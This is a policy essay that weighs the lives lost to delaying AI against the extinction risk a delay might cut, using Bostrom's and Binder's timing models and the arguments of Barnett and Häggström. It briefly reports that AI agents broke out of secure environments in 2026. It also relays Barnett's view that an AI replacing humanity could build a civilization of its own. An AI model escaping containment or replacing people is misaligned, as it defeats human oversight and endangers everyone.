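In his manifesto, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that preventing an AI that could have saved those people is "a form of murder". The accusation also applies to anyone who releases an AI that kills people, so we can't use it to decide which risk to take. But the harm he describes is real. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

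About 60 million people die each year out of some 8.2 billion, or 0.73 percent. Suppose AI would prevent every one of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then cost 60 million lives. Cutting the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average, since that is 1 percent of 8.2 billion. Counting only people now alive, the two effects balance when

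reduction in extinction risk = 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percentage points

The delay saves lives overall if it reduces the risk by more than that. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|
| One-year delay, and AI would prevent every death | 0.73 points |
| AI would prevent only half of deaths | 0.37 points |
| AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, in which case there are no cures | 0.59 points |
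| The delay lasts 75 days | 0.15 points |
| The delay lasts ten years | 7.3 points |
| AI would not extend normal lifespans, so each person who dies during the delay loses 15 years, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.27 points |

The basic calculation overstates the harm of delay in one respect, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing AI while developers held back the next generation. But it also leaves out some harms, such as the poverty and illness of people who survive the delay.

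Whether a delay can reduce the risk enough to be justified depends on how dangerous AI is. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, a year of safety work has to remove about one-fourteenth of it to justify the delay. If the risk is 1 percent, the same year has to remove nearly three-quarters of it, which is much less plausible. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about the delay, even if they value lives in the same way.

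The break-even point also varies with age and health. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying within a year. On purely selfish grounds, that person should accept a year's delay if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.07 percentage points. A very old person with a 10 percent chance of dying that year would want a reduction of at least 10 points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer AI to arrive sooner, and that giving their interests extra weight is a reason to move faster.

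### Barnett's case for acceleration

Barnett accepts that the decision depends on numbers of this kind. He would support a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Both judgments are consistent with the table. He says that nearly a billion people would die during a ten-year delay. At the present death rate the figure would be about 600 million, but his conclusion holds with either number.

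He opposes slowing AI because he thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that a delay would hardly change the odds. He points out that airplanes, elevators and anesthesia became safer through wide use, as people saw what went wrong and fixed the next version. In his view, language models have improved in the same way, and nobody has shown that their good behavior is an act.

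This is a strong argument against stopping all work on AI to think about safety in the abstract. It is weaker against pacing, which would give people more time to use each generation of models and correct its faults before the next one arrived. People also have to survive accidents to learn from them. The AI agents that broke out of secure environments in 2026 make the record look less reassuring than Barnett suggests.

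Barnett also argues that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would be powerful enough to cure aging, so people who take the danger seriously should take the benefits equally seriously. He is right that the two abilities are likely to go together, but that does not make the two outcomes equally likely. Extinction would also be permanent, whereas developers who wait could still use the AI to find cures later, though too late for people who die in the meantime.

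### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live, but could expect another 1,400 if superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If building it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

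(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If AI would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33 percent. These figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it. Most supporters of a pause want something in between, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building it eventually.

His next model asks how long to wait while safety research makes AI less dangerous. The best delay, in years, is

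t = (1 / r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk of catastrophe, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after superintelligence. If the expression inside the square brackets is 1 or less, there should be no delay.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent, or one in 40, to match the 40 years of remaining life. But most people now alive will die toward the end of that period or later. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's population, whereas 2.5 percent would be about 205 million a year. The last column of the table uses the current death rate in his formula.

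| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Bostrom's best delay | Best delay at today's death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |

The longest delays in the last column are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, Bostrom's shortcut makes a large difference. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, it shortens the delay from a decade to less than a year.

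When he gave less weight to the distant future but kept the risk at 20 percent, the best delay rose from 8 months to 2.6 years. It fell to zero when he also assumed that life would be twice as good after superintelligence. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

In his more detailed models, he assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop AI quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's waiting period for new models has a similar rationale, though Amodei also wants to slow development itself.

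Bostrom worries that a pause might go wrong in practice. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause when it mattered. Officials might also keep putting off the launch. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to work on safety, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. He also thinks the United States and China might be able to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking compliance. He therefore argues against long or badly designed pauses, not against all coordination.

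In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" under present circumstances. At 58, he is not impatient for superintelligence, because he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Counting future generations

The calculations so far count only people already alive. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future people from living, a one-year delay breaks even when it reduces the risk of extinction by only about 0.006 percentage points. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make humanity more likely to survive. His 2026 paper deliberately leaves future generations out.

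Including them does not justify waiting forever, because other disasters could destroy civilization in the meantime. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs those dangers against the risk from AI. In his model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would improve humanity's chances by no more than the year's other dangers would reduce them. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, as before, and something else has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying civilization each year. The best delay is then about 29 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1 percent. With the same forecast of AI risk, Bostrom's formula gave a delay of 8 months, or 11 years at today's death rate.

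Barnett would leave the trillion people out of the calculation. He argues that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over millions of years. He also argues that if AI replaced humanity, the loss would be terrible for the eight billion people now alive, but the AI would probably build a civilization of its own, so the future would not be empty. Others reply that machines might have no conscious experience, so their civilization might be worth nothing. Barnett thinks this objection is confused, because he sees no reason why only biological brains should matter morally. His doubts about prediction are reasonable for most policies, but we can be confident that an extinct humanity will have no descendants, and anyone who cares about human descendants in particular has a reason to count them.

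Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept even greater risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make extinction less likely. For example, a technique that halved the danger might persuade a selfish developer to launch years earlier.
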